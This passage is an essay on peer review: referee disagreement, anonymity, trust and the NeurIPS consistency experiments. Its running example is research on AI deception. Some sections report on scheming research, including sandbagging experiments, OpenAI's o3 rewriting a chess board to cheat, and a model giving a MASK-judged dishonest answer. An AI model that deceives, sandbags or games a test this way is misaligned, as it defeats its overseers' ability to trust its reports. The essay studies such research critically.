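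For their other study, two raters coded 423 reviews of 221 philosophy and psychology papers submitted to a cognitive science conference in 2007. The raters did not see the names of authors or referees and did not know what the study was testing. Reviews in the two disciplines contained similar amounts of praise and criticism, but the philosophy reviews were more often rude. About 13% of the philosophy papers and 7% of the psychology papers received inflammatory comments, and almost a third of the philosophy reviews that recommended rejection contained them. The conference, which had no quota for acceptances, rejected about 41% of the philosophy submissions and 20% of the psychology ones.

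Lee and Schunn suggest that philosophers learn in their training to give more weight to a paper's faults than to its merits, and apply the shared criteria accordingly. The figures fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that the philosophy papers were worse or suited the conference less well. The study had no independent measure of quality to settle the matter, and one would be hard to find, since people usually measure a paper's quality by asking referees.

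Lee and Schunn propose an unusual kind of diversity as the remedy. A community needs people who differ in their assumptions about who deserves to be believed and how much a fault should count against a paper. Recruiting people from neglected groups will not automatically produce this diversity, because those people often absorb the same stereotypes as everyone else.

But disagreement between referees is not always a fault. In *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (2012), Carole Lee argues that researchers who treat low agreement as damning overlook legitimate differences over how to interpret and apply criteria. For example, two referees who disagree about whether a result is novel may both be doing their job.

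### Sample, delegates or filter

People who think referees can stand in for a field may mean that the referees are a sample of its perspectives, delegates who apply its agreed standards, or a first filter before the field does its own criticism. We can see how much depends on which they mean by imagining the paper on deception with two different flaws.

One is a statistical error. Suppose the authors also claim that their method beats an older one, because it left five deceptive answers in 1,000 and the older method left 15. If the methods were equally good and the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in forty, so the authors call the difference significant. But a referee notices that the 1,000 questions are really 100 questions, each worded ten ways. A model that deceives people on one wording will tend to do so on the others, so the answers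 are not independent.

The standard correction for this is to divide the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of wordings of each question and *ρ* is the correlation between answers to different wordings of the same question. With ten wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 1,000 answers count as about 182 independent ones. Chance alone would then produce the gap about one time in three, so the gap is not good evidence that the new method is better than the old one.

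The other problem is that two referees agree about every number in the paper but disagree about whether the test measures deception. One thinks a model deceives when it contradicts what it has just read in its instructions. The second thinks the model recognised an invented story and played its part.

**Referees as a sample.** Referees who serve as a sample must reflect the range of views in the field, so the editor has to choose them partly for their differences, which most of the philosophy editors did not do. Choosing them this way would be wasted effort for the statistical error, because the editor only needs somebody who knows the correction. For the dispute over the test, a range of opinion is useful because the editor can learn from a split among the referees that the question is open. But the editor must then turn the split into a single decision. On the six-point scale that NeurIPS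 uses, a two and a six average the same as two fours, although the first pair of referees may disagree about whether the paper measured anything.

Longino's tempered equality also requires a hearing for every relevant perspective, including one that only a handful of people hold. A panel that reflects the field's opinions in proportion may not meet this requirement. If nine in ten researchers trusted the deception test, three referees chosen at random would usually all trust it. That panel would be representative but would lack the critic the paper needed. Lee (2015) raises the possibility that a community may sometimes do best with a good distribution of partial reviewing instead of impartial reviewing everywhere. If so, several journals with different leanings might represent a field better than one carefully balanced panel.

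**Referees as delegates.** Delegates apply a field's standards on its behalf. They need standards that the field has agreed on, that anyone can look up, and that competent people would apply in much the same way. This reading is the closest to Ucko's dissertation. One delegate who knows the correction is enough to handle the statistical error, and her opinions about AI do not matter, because anybody with the data can check her arithmetic.

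Referees cannot stand in for the field on the deception test, because the field has no agreed rule for them to apply. The referee who accepts the test and the one who rejects it may both be careful and sincere. Whichever one the editor follows, one person's opinion about what the standard should be will pass for the field's judgment.

Much of what referees assess lies between these two problems. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, drew ten main criteria from thirteen sets of review guidelines and asked how well a referee could check each one before the decision. They rate only completeness of reporting as relatively reliable to check. For five other criteria, including technical soundness and reproducibility, they think the referee has limited evidence. For novelty, significance, clarity and fit with the venue, they think no reliable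 answer is available before the decision. This classification is itself a judgment, and it seems too pessimistic about soundness when the paper is a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. But if it is roughly right, referees can act purely as delegates for only a small part of the review form.

Wang and colleagues propose to limit the damage by separating criticism from decision. A referee who raised an objection could not on their own turn it into a recommendation. A second person would first check that the objection was clear and supported, the authors could challenge it, and the record would show any influential objection that later proved baseless. This would catch a referee who got the statistical correction wrong. It would help less with the dispute over the deception test, because the second person could not decide whether the objection was supported without taking a view on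 what counts as evidence of deception.

On the most modest reading, referees act as a first filter, keeping out papers with plain defects and leaving the field to judge the rest. Richard Horton, editor of *The Lancet*, took a similar view when he called peer review "just a crude means of discovering the acceptability – not the validity" of a finding (quoted in Crease).

Peer review can work as a filter without agreed answers to the hard questions, but only if readers treat acceptance as the start of a discussion and critics have the means and inclination to reply. The public doesn't always see acceptance that way. Ucko recalls a chant from the March for Science demonstrations, where crowds demanded evidence-based science "after peer review", as if the referees' decision ended the discussion.

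Here a referee who catches the statistical error saves other readers from having to find it, and if she misses it, a reader with the data may still find it. In the dispute over the test, a good filter would let the paper through, provided the authors said their measure was contested, and would also let through a paper attacking the measure. The worst mistake in filtering is to block one side, because researchers can criticise a weak paper that gets in but cannot answer one they never see. Editors who give extra weight to negative reviews make that mistake more likely. Preprints reduce the harm in AI safety, since a rejected paper can stay online.

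### How settled the standards are in AI safety

Some standards in AI safety are fairly settled. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) sharply criticize research on scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. But they praise the field's high standards for releasing data and code, and note that more papers now use control conditions and report statistics. When a referee asks for missing code, almost any colleague would want it too.

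Researchers agree much less about what would show that a model schemes. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers had no clear test for language and relied on impressive anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

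Summerfield and colleagues think that researchers have defined scheming but have no clear theory of what would count as evidence for it. One experiment they criticise tested sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. Summerfield and colleagues object that a model that simply follows instructions would do the same. Discussing a study of models playing chess against a strong program, they reject the idea that an unexpected move may be an attempt to cheat, since it may just be a bad move. But they accept that OpenAI's o3 often cheated, because it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games.

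As far as they could tell in July 2025, none of the main studies they cited as evidence of scheming had been through formal peer review. So referees had little chance to work out common standards by applying them to these papers.

The imagined dispute over the deception test closely resembles a real one. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) examined MASK, a set of tests that pressure models to lie. In one, the model plays a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told him everything was secure, which MASK would count as dishonest. But the model also described its own ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins, like a character in a thriller. Smith and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, asked the model what job the person who wrote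 such a prompt probably had, and AI safety researcher was among the most common guesses.

Smith and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether a model in this position is trying to deceive anyone, though they acknowledge that asking about a story's realism may itself make the model doubt it. They also note that MASK's creators meant it to measure how readily models lie, and not necessarily to label single answers. The AI company xAI uses MASK in its risk management framework. A referee could therefore cite an established use to support treating MASK scores as evidence about honesty, or cite Smith and colleagues to reject them.

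Smith and colleagues do suggest how researchers might make progress. They imagine a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets it let out. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation. Researchers can similarly vary what a model believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes. If the field came to require such experiments, a referee could check for them as its delegate. But the experiments depend on working out what a model believes. Smith and colleagues think this is difficult at best, and that the facts about current models may not even determine an answer.

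The two groups of critics also differ over one of the most common kinds of evidence, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Smith and colleagues hold that researchers can usually label a case with confidence when the model clearly states in its chain of thought that it intends to deceive. They worry mainly about deception that leaves no such trace. Summerfield and colleagues stress that experts dispute whether this text reveals how a model reached its answer, and they object to claims that models "understand" that they are scheming. If the paper on deception quoted a model's written plan to mislead a user, one referee could reasonably call the plan the paper's best evidence, and another could ask the authors to withdraw the conclusion they drew from it.

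An editor may not find out that such a dispute exists. Summerfield and colleagues observe that most of the papers claiming to find scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors in a tight-knit community, whose members have argued that AI at least as capable as humans could arrive soon. These authors are also obvious choices for referees. If all three referees came from that group, they might well agree about the test, and the editor could easily mistake their agreement for a settled standard.

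## Anonymity and trust in refereeing

An editor can check whether three referees belong to the same small group, but readers of the published paper cannot, because most journals never release the referees' names. Journals keep names secret for several reasons, and each reason requires hiding different names, from different people, for a different length of time.

### Hiding the authors' names

Journals hide authors' names from referees so that referees judge the work rather than the author. They hide referees' names from authors so that referees can write what they think. Many journals do both, but an argument for one practice does not support the other.

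Ballantyne and Celniker (2024), in *No Peeking*, defend hiding authors' names by default. They call information task-relevant if it is good evidence on the question the referee has to answer, and argue that journals should hide everything else unless doing so has a serious drawback. Knowing who wrote the paper on deception gives a referee no evidence about whether its sample was large enough. Yet names influence referees. In one field experiment that Ballantyne and Celniker describe, researchers were more willing to review a manuscript, and to recommend it, when the journal named a Nobel Prize winner as its corresponding author than when it gave no name or named someone with little standing.

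An author's good record can also be evidence of a paper's quality. Ballantyne and Celniker admit that if 95% of an author's past papers were good, a referee who could tell good papers from bad less reliably than that would do better to go by the name. But referees rarely know a record that well, since failed projects are seldom published. Ballantyne and Celniker also cite a study of submissions to a conference on the psychology of judgment. Referees who saw the names favoured senior co-authors and marked down Asian authors, but their scores were no better than those of referees who saw no names at predicting the quality of the work, attendance at talks or later publication.

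Whether to hide an author's employer from referees is a harder question than whether to hide an author's fame. A referee who knew that the deception paper came from employees of the company selling the model would have a reason to examine closely the assumption that the test measures deception. On Longino's account, referees should look for assumptions of this sort. Ballantyne and Celniker let each field decide what is relevant, and they allow the answer to change during a review. A journal could therefore ask the referee to judge the method first, then reveal the authors' employers and funding before the referee makes a final recommendation.

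In a small field, referees may guess who wrote a paper even when names are hidden. A paper that reports experiments on a lab's unreleased model more or less reveals which lab wrote it. Ballantyne and Celniker cite a review of studies from several disciplines in which hiding authors' names worked between 53% and 79% of the time. They think it is worth doing even in small fields, because fields grow and because it most helps newcomers, whose names count against them.

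### Why journals hide the referees

The usual argument for keeping referees anonymous is that criticism can be dangerous to the critic. A young researcher who finds a fatal flaw in a famous colleague's paper may apply to that colleague for a job two years later. An opinion article in Scientific American makes the same point about grants, where a referee without a permanent post may not dare to criticise a large senior team. In AI safety, a paper's author may work for one of the few labs that hire in the field or decide which outsiders can study their models.

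Ucko made a different argument in the 2015 talk, saying that a community lacks the resources to evaluate every paper together, so it substitutes a representative, and that keeping this person anonymous strengthens trust in the process. The argument borrows from the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what race, class or sex they would have in it. They could not rig the rules in their own favour. Crease reports that Ucko puts the author behind a similar veil. Authors who do not know who will judge them cannot write for that person's tastes, so they have to explain their methods fully enough to convince anyone.

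The deception paper could leave out its defence of the test if its referee were known to trust the test already, but would do well to include it otherwise. Anonymity would then serve Longino's purpose rather well, since it would push authors to state a background assumption they might otherwise have left out.

The comparison with Rawls is loose, however, because Rawls's people do not know their own place in society, while Ucko's authors know theirs and do not know only who will referee their papers. Authors who can guess the likely referees will also write for them rather than for everyone.

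The argument also justifies less secrecy than journals practise. Once a journal has accepted a paper, its authors can no longer reshape it to please a referee, so the journal could then print the referees' names without weakening the incentive that interests Ucko. Protecting referees from reprisal, however, requires keeping their names secret for as long as the author could harm them, which may be a whole career. Ballantyne and Celniker favour hiding the names during review and publishing them afterwards, to hold referees to account. But referees who expect to be named in six months have nearly as much reason to be cautious as those who sign their reports.

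Secrecy also leaves readers no way to tell whether an editor has followed Ucko's later advice to recruit a wider range of referees.

### Objections to the secrecy

The Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard complained in 1846 that newspapers printed anonymous articles. He thought that people who do not sign what they write need not commit themselves to it, and so they judge rashly and slander others. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later made the same complaint about the internet. Contemptuous reports from unnamed referees show a similar problem.

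Crease and Ucko reply that nobody mediates between a newspaper's anonymous writer and its reader, whereas a journal has an editor who knows the referee's name. The editor can interpret a harsh report knowing who wrote it, and can stop using a referee who behaves badly. This is a good answer when the editor has time to do so. According to ICLR, 18,054 referees wrote 76,139 reviews for its 2026 conference. The organisers asked area chairs to flag poor reviews and planned to drop referees who were flagged repeatedly. That is a real sanction, but area chairs can spot careless reports more easily than clever unfair ones.

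Willmott (2021), who works in management studies, thinks in *Blinding faith* that secrecy protects editors as well as referees. He describes editors who cited confidentiality and other ethical principles to stop people asking how they had handled a manuscript. If journals published the reports and the authors' replies, outsiders could see when an editor had relied on an incompetent report or pushed an author to change a paper's argument. Willmott accepts that the experiences he describes may be exceptional, exaggerated or even invented, but says nobody can find out while the process stays secret. He is right, but for the same reason he cannot show that such abuses are common.

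Willmott also doubts that reprisals are much of a danger. He repeats another writer's question about how many senior people have nothing better to do than pursue vendettas against junior critics. He argues that several people usually decide on a grant or an appointment, so one angry author should not do much harm. Under open review, a referee could also answer an abusive author in public with the editor's support. These arguments are more convincing for management studies, where there are many universities to work at, than for AI safety, where a single lab can decide who sees its unreleased models. Fear can also silence a referee even if the author would never have retaliated.

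Confidential reports also conflict with Longino's norm of public criticism. Journals can remove much of the conflict by publishing the report without the referee's name. If a referee objects that a model may recognise a test question, readers can consider the objection without knowing who raised it. Leaving out the name may even help, since Longino wants people to be persuaded by the argument and not by the status of whoever makes it.

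But readers of unsigned reports cannot check whether every relevant perspective got a hearing unless they know something about the referees. Suppose a journal publishes three unsigned reports on the deception paper, and all three accept the test. The editor may have asked three members of one circle, or three people with very different views. Agreement among people with different views is much better evidence that the test is sound, yet the published reports could be word for word the same in either case.

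A similar complaint comes from mathematics. When a journal publishes a paper it should have rejected, other mathematicians are often angry with the referees. Anonymity then protects the referees "from the readers rather than the authors", according to the 2002 essay *Scholarly mathematical communication at a crossroads*. The essay recommends signed public reviews, like those mathematicians already write for reviewing services after a paper appears.

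### Experiments with names

Two medical journals tested what happens when authors learn who refereed their papers. Susan van Rooyen and colleagues (1999), in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations*, ran a randomised trial at the *British Medical Journal*. They sent each of 125 papers to two referees and randomly chose one to be named to the authors. Editors and authors rated the reports on a five-point scale. Anonymous referees averaged 3.06 and named ones 3.09, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups also made similar recommendations and took about as long. But 35% of those asked to reveal their names declined to review, compared with 23% of those who could stay anonymous.

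Elizabeth Walsh and colleagues (2000), in *Open peer review*, found larger effects at the *British Journal of Psychiatry*. They asked referees if they would sign their reports, and 245 (76%) agreed. They then decided at random whether the reports on 408 manuscripts assigned to these referees would be signed. The signed reports were better and more courteous, took longer to write, and were more likely to recommend publication.

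The trial at the psychiatry journal excluded referees who refused to sign, presumably those with most to fear from it. The more favourable verdicts in signed reviews are also hard to interpret, because referees who sign may look harder for a paper's merits or may withhold objections they would have made anonymously. Neither trial could count the objections that referees decided not to write down.

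Even the modest rise in refusals at the *British Medical Journal* could matter in a small field. If an editor had seven qualified people to ask and they behaved like the medical referees, on average about 5.4 would agree to review anonymously and about 4.6 under their own names. A large medical journal can easily replace the missing referee, but an editor looking for someone who understands tests for deception in language models might not find a replacement. The missing referee might also be the one person inclined to object.

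In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other*, Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024) tested whether it helps to hide referees' names from one another. They randomly divided the papers and referees at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence into two groups. In one group, the referees of a paper could see each other's names while they discussed it, and in the other they could not. Authors and referees never learned each other's names in either group. After withdrawals, 632 papers remained, with 289 referees in each group.

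Final decisions were closer to the senior referees' scores when referees could see each other's names. If visible names made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in 25 (*p* = 0.04). Referees whose names were hidden wrote slightly more, 0.53 posts per paper against 0.46. Most of the increase came from senior referees, while junior referees posted almost equally often in both groups. The researchers found no difference in politeness. About 7% of the 167 people who answered a survey question said they had experienced dishonest behaviour, at this conference or elsewhere, because referees could see each other's names.

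These effects are small, and since the researchers asked seven questions, one result at p = 0.04 is not strong evidence. It is also unclear whether the influence of senior referees is a fault. Longino's tempered equality allows more authority to people who know more, as professors sometimes do. The researchers counted research scientists and engineers as senior along with professors, and their published results do not separate deference to knowledge from deference to rank. Still, hiding referees' identities from one another takes no information away from readers, who would not have seen the names anyway.

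### What referees fear, and what happened in the leak

*ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger survey, which asked people in machine learning about publishing reviews. The survey received 2,385 complete responses in August and September 2025. The organisers of ICLR 2025 sent the questions through OpenReview to all of that conference's authors, referees and organisers. All the policies in the survey kept referees' names secret and differed only in how much else the public could see.

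About a third of respondents feared being identified if a conference published their reviews, and about 45% did not. Senior people were about as worried as junior ones, which is surprising if the main danger is reprisal by powerful people. Nearly half said the prospect of publication gave them more incentive to write a good review, and 57% thought openness made decisions fairer.

About 80% of respondents said they were equally critical when reviews might become public, while 12% said they became more critical and 6% less critical. But among those most afraid of being identified, about 26% said they became less critical and 17% more critical. Some respondents explained that they wanted to avoid public fights, and others that they feared retaliation or losing their reputation.

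These answers describe what people believe about themselves, and the sample leans towards openness because ICLR publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones, and people who dislike that can submit elsewhere. Even in this sample, 28% of authors said they sometimes avoid conferences with such a policy. Only 24% of respondents were comfortable commenting under their own names on papers they had neither written nor reviewed, while 44% would comment only anonymously and 32% were not comfortable commenting at all. If a field required all criticism to be signed, rather few of these people would comment.

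Respondents answered before the November 2025 OpenReview leak, so their fears may have grown since. ICLR reports that the leak covered more than 10,000 papers, or 45% of those at the conference. OpenReview fixed the flaw about an hour after ICLR's organisers heard of it, but within another hour the organisers learned that the data were already circulating. By the next morning, someone had posted comments naming the referees of 600 papers. Some of the harassment that followed came from people who were neither authors nor referees, as did offers of bribes.

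The organisers also heard that people might have known about the flaw since 11 November, more than two weeks before the alarm. They later dated it to the start of the period in which authors reply to reviews, so the rollback returned every score to its value before that period. This removed the changes referees had made under pressure, but also those they had made because an author had answered them well. Longino's norm of uptake depends on the second kind, which the new area chairs had to reconstruct from the written discussion.

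ICLR's organisers later found that acceptances had followed referees' opinions much as they had in earlier years, and concluded that the approach had worked. That similarity is reassuring about the conference as a whole, but it cannot show that each paper got the decision it would otherwise have had.

By contrast, the organisers of ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which handles reviewing for conferences on language processing, said that the leak had a very minor effect on them. Referees had finished nearly all their reviews, so it could have influenced only a few very late ones (ARR, 2025). Organisers elsewhere warned people not to exploit the leaked names. NeurIPS treats any use or sharing of them as a serious violation in *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct*, and ICML promised referees that it would not tolerate harassment in *To Our Reviewers* (2025), published as it began recruiting for its 2026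 conference.

The leak is good evidence that some people will pressure referees whose names they know while the decision is still open. It is weaker evidence about reprisals years later, so it supports keeping names secret until the decision more clearly than keeping them secret permanently.

### Guessing the name in a small field

In a small field, authors may be able to identify a referee without a leak. Suppose only seven people could competently referee the paper on deception, and its authors know all seven. Before they read a report, the authors have no reason to suspect anyone in particular, so they give each of the seven a probability of 1/7 of having written it. The report contains an odd turn of phrase and a complaint about baselines that one of the seven often makes at conferences. The authors judge that this person is six times as likely as any of the others to write this way.

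Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given evidence, multiplies each person's starting probability by the relative likelihood of the evidence. This gives the suspect a weight of 6 × 1/7, or 6/7, and the other six a weight of 1/7 each, which also adds up to 6/7. Because the two totals are equal, the suspect's probability rises to 1/2, and each of the others falls to 1/12. In general, if there are *N* equally likely referees and the clue is *L* times more likely to come from one than from any other, that referee's probability becomes *L*/(*L* + *N* − 1).

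With 100 possible referees, the same clue would raise the suspect's probability from 1% to only about 6%. With seven possible referees, a second independent clue of the same strength would raise it from 50% to about 86%. Anonymity protects referees less in a small field because fewer people could have written the review. It also puts people who never refereed the paper at risk of blame, since authors who acted on the first clue alone in the seven-referee case would accuse an innocent colleague half the time.

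The factor of six is invented, but real clues can be much stronger. *ECHO* (Wang and Luo, 2026) presents software that compares an anonymous review with papers submitted to the same venue and with their authors' replies to referees. At many conferences the authors are also referees, so one of those papers may be the reviewer's own. The software checks for shared technical interests and habits of style, such as punctuation and the use of small words.

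Since conferences do not reveal who wrote which review, Wang and Luo tested the method on journals whose referees sign their reviews. They removed the names from 298 reviews and had the software choose from a set of papers on related subjects, typically 414 for each review. Its first guess was the referee's own paper 34.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. With a stronger language model for the last step, it was right 56.4% of the time. Using an AI to rewrite the text and disguise its style reduced the clues but did not remove them.

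The test was easier than real life in some ways. The referee's own paper was always among the candidates, which would not be true of referees who had submitted nothing, and a correct match identified only a paper, which may have several authors. The referees also knew that their names would appear, so they had no reason to disguise themselves. Seven specialists in the same narrow subject may be harder to tell apart than 414 people in a broad research area. But authors in a small field have information about their colleagues that the software lacked, including who turned down an invitation to collaborate and what people said in private conversations.

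Ucko's veil therefore works worst where referees most need protection. The deception paper's authors, who have a motive to retaliate, may have a fair idea of who refereed it. Readers have a reason to check whether the referee worked for a lab, but they cannot find out because they do not know the seven candidates or their habits.

A journal that printed each referee's type of employer to help readers would also help authors identify the referee. If the report on the deception paper said "employed by an AI lab", and three of the seven candidates, including the suspect, worked for labs, the authors could rule out the other four. The suspect's probability would rise from 1/2 to 6/(6 + 2), or 3/4. The journal could avoid this by publishing only yearly totals, for example that labs employed 40 of its 100 referees. Readers would then know how often the journal used referees from labs, but nothing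 about who had judged a particular paper.

### Relying on people one cannot check

When referees are anonymous, readers have to trust mainly the editor. According to *Contextual Trust* (2023), most philosophical discussions of trust start from Annette Baier's 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust". Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance. Kant's neighbours, for example, are said to have relied on his daily walk to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they would have been late, but he would not have betrayed them. Trusting someone means relying on their goodwill as well as their habits, and it leaves a person open to betrayal. Baier was particularly interested in trust between people of unequal power.

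Refereeing involves several such relationships. Authors trust referees to read carefully and not to steal unpublished ideas. Referees trust the editor to keep their names secret, and the editor trusts them to declare conflicts of interest. Readers trust the editor to have found referees able and willing to notice what was wrong with the paper. Authors can at least read the reports and appeal against a bad decision, but at most journals readers see only the published paper.

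The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) that scientists cannot avoid this kind of dependence. In a large collaboration, no member can check everything in the joint paper, so each has to trust the others. Whether this trust is reasonable depends on how honest, competent and careful the others are, and on whether they know the limits of their knowledge. Hardwig did not think that refereeing removes the need for trust, because referees usually have to trust the reported data too. A referee of the deception paper who has not rerun the experiment is trusting its authors, and readers then trust the referee.

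Hardwig's account suggests that anonymity gives readers less reason to trust referees. If it is reasonable to believe someone only when there are grounds for thinking them honest and competent, readers need to know something about the referee, and anonymity hides that information. In a published exchange with Reinhart, Stephanie Dawson, who runs the publishing platform ScienceOpen, argues that naming referees can increase trust for a similar reason.

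Ucko replies that authors trust the refereeing system rather than particular people. They know how refereeing works and that an editor has an interest in replacing an irresponsible referee. The physicist John Ziman compared scientists to citizens who take turns as the accused, the judge and the jury in a series of trials, which helps explain why authors might accept the system. Someone who referees unfairly this year will be an author next year and may be refereed unfairly in turn, and someone who has been an editor knows what editors can and cannot see.

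Rotation gives people a reason to maintain fair rules only if they actually change places. Ucko, a professional editor himself, points out that professional editors do no research and so never stand in the author's place. A lab researcher who publishes mostly on the company's own website may referee for a journal without ever needing its approval. Policymakers, journalists and the public read the results but never take a turn. They have no experience of the system to base their trust on, and cannot punish anyone who abuses it.

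Baier's test for trust between unequal parties is, roughly, that a relationship of trust is decent if it would survive each side learning what the other is relying on. An editor who hides a referee's name to protect a junior researcher could explain this to readers, and most would go on trusting the journal. But if the editor chose three friends of the author, he is relying on readers' ignorance, and they would stop trusting the journal if they found out. Readers can't tell from outside which kind of editor they are dealing with.

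Readers would have better grounds for trust if someone other than the editor could tell these cases apart. A journal could publish unsigned referee reports and yearly totals of referees by employer, and let someone independent of the journal inspect the names behind a sample of decisions. The inspector could report whether the three referees who approved the deception test had all worked together, without naming them, but could not say whether the test was valid.

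## What a small number of referees can and cannot catch

Suppose an inspector checked who refereed the deception paper and found three honest, competent people with no ties to the authors, to any lab or to one another. Readers would have good reason to trust the editor, but they still would not know how many of the paper's faults three people are likely to notice, or whether three other referees would have reached the same verdict.

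### Two committees, the same papers

The organisers of NeurIPS have twice tested how much a verdict depends on who reviews the paper. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 as the conference's program chairs and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They sent about a tenth of the submissions to two committees that worked separately. The committees disagreed about 43 (26%) of the 166 papers that completed the process. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists, so a rerun of the conference would have replaced about half its programme.

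The 2021 program chairs repeated the experiment on 882 papers, as they report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. Two committees accepting papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35%. As before, about half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other.

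The 23% disagreement rate could be too low or too high. It treats 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews as agreements, and excluding those papers raises the rate to about 27%. But area chairs had marked many of their decisions as ones that could go either way, and counting near misses as agreements lowers the rate to 16%.

For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions. An editor who saw only one committee's decision would have thought the case was clear. The committees also disagreed about which papers needed an ethics review. One flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with only three in common.

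Nobody has repeated the experiment since, but *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public scores to estimate how often two committees would have disagreed at ICLR between 2017 and 2025. They would have disagreed on an estimated 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend as the conference grew more than twentyfold. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the same method gave 21.9% when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment, where the comparable figure was 26.6%.

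Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to the scores. They divided each score into a part shared by all of a paper's referees, a part due to the referee's general generosity or severity, and a part specific to that referee's view of that paper. Once they removed the differences in generosity, the shared and specific parts were almost exactly equal in size. They call the shared part objective quality, but the calculation shows only that the referees had it in common. As they point out, two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and be wrong. According to *APRES* (2026), committees of language models agree with one another more than human committees do, but that alone does not make them better judges.

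Cortes and Lawrence even suggest that some inconsistency is useful. If referees will make mistakes anyway, it may be better for them to make different ones, so that they don't reject the same kind of paper every time.

They also counted how many citations the 2014 papers had received seven years later. Scores had no detectable relation to citations among accepted papers, but rejected papers with lower scores tended to have fewer citations. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) concludes from 52 published studies that referees are more reliable at keeping out unacceptable work than at ranking good work. The citation pattern fits that conclusion, though citations are a poor measure of whether a paper is right. This is some support for treating referees as a first filter.

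### Errors planted on purpose

These experiments cannot show how much referees miss, because nobody knows how many faults each paper had. So in the 1990s several medical researchers planted faults themselves. Magne Nylenna and colleagues wrote two fake manuscripts with obvious mistakes of method, such as unsuitable statistical tests, and graded referees on how many they caught. The average grade was 1.7 out of 4, according to American Scientist's *A Troubled Tradition* (2011), and more than a third of the referees did not comment on the methods at all. Fiona Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had accepted. The 221 referees who reported on it mentioned an average of two. Hiding the authors' names, or asking referees to sign, made no significant difference to that number.

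Other trials had similar results. Boudreau describes one at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* in which 203 referees read a report of an invented drug trial and missed 68% of its ten major errors. *Keep calm and carry on* summarises a later study of *British Medical Journal* referees, in which several hundred people read each of three weakened papers and found, on average, between 2.6 and 3.0 of nine major errors.

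A typical referee in these studies therefore reported between a quarter and two fifths of the serious faults. Some may have noticed more than they wrote down, since a referee who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the others. The studies also come from medicine, and most are about thirty years old.

A panel finds more when its members overlook different things. If three of Godlee's referees had searched independently, and the eight weaknesses had been equally easy to spot, they would together have mentioned between four and five on average. If all three had noticed the same two, the second and third would have added nothing.

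Newer evidence suggests that there is little overlap in the points referees raise. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split the public reviews of 298 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment into separate points and match those that different referees had worded differently. The two committees for a paper typically had seven or eight referees in total, who raised 27 distinct points. One referee raised about 20% of these, and a committee of three or four raised 57%. Only a third of the points that referees made were also made by someone on the other committee.

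Liu and colleagues estimated that more referees from the same pool would eventually have raised about 90 points on a typical paper, far more than 27. They used a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species in a forest they have not yet seen, based on the number they have seen only once or twice. A single committee raised 18% of the estimated total.

More referees would have found more to say, but some of it would have been wrong. A language model checked the reviewers' concrete claims against 101 of the papers and found that the papers contradicted 18% of the claims. The model read the final versions, so some of those criticisms may have been fair until the authors acted on them. Surprisingly, points that both committees had raised were no more likely to pass the check than points that only one had raised.

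Neither kind of study can detect a mistake that everybody makes. Researchers can plant only errors they recognise, and Liu's estimate covers only points that someone in the existing pool would eventually raise.

### What correlated errors do to a panel

Correlated error is the tendency of judges to make the same mistake because they share its cause, such as a teacher, a textbook or a favourite test. Statisticians have a simple way to calculate how much it weakens a panel.

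Suppose each referee's score differs from what the paper deserves by some error, and these errors have variance *σ*². If the errors of *n* referees are independent, the error in their average score has variance *σ*²/*n*, so it shrinks steadily as the panel grows. If the errors of any two referees have correlation *r*, the variance is *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, which is larger. Comparing the two expressions gives the number of independent referees that the panel is worth:

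*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This is the same correction that reduced the deception paper's 1,000 answers to about 182, applied to referees instead of questions. As the panel grows, the number of independent referees it is equivalent to approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it.

| Correlation between errors (*r*) | 3 referees are worth | 10 referees are worth | 100 referees are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
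| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

With a correlation of 0.5, an editor would learn about as much from averaging a hundred referees as from averaging two independent ones.

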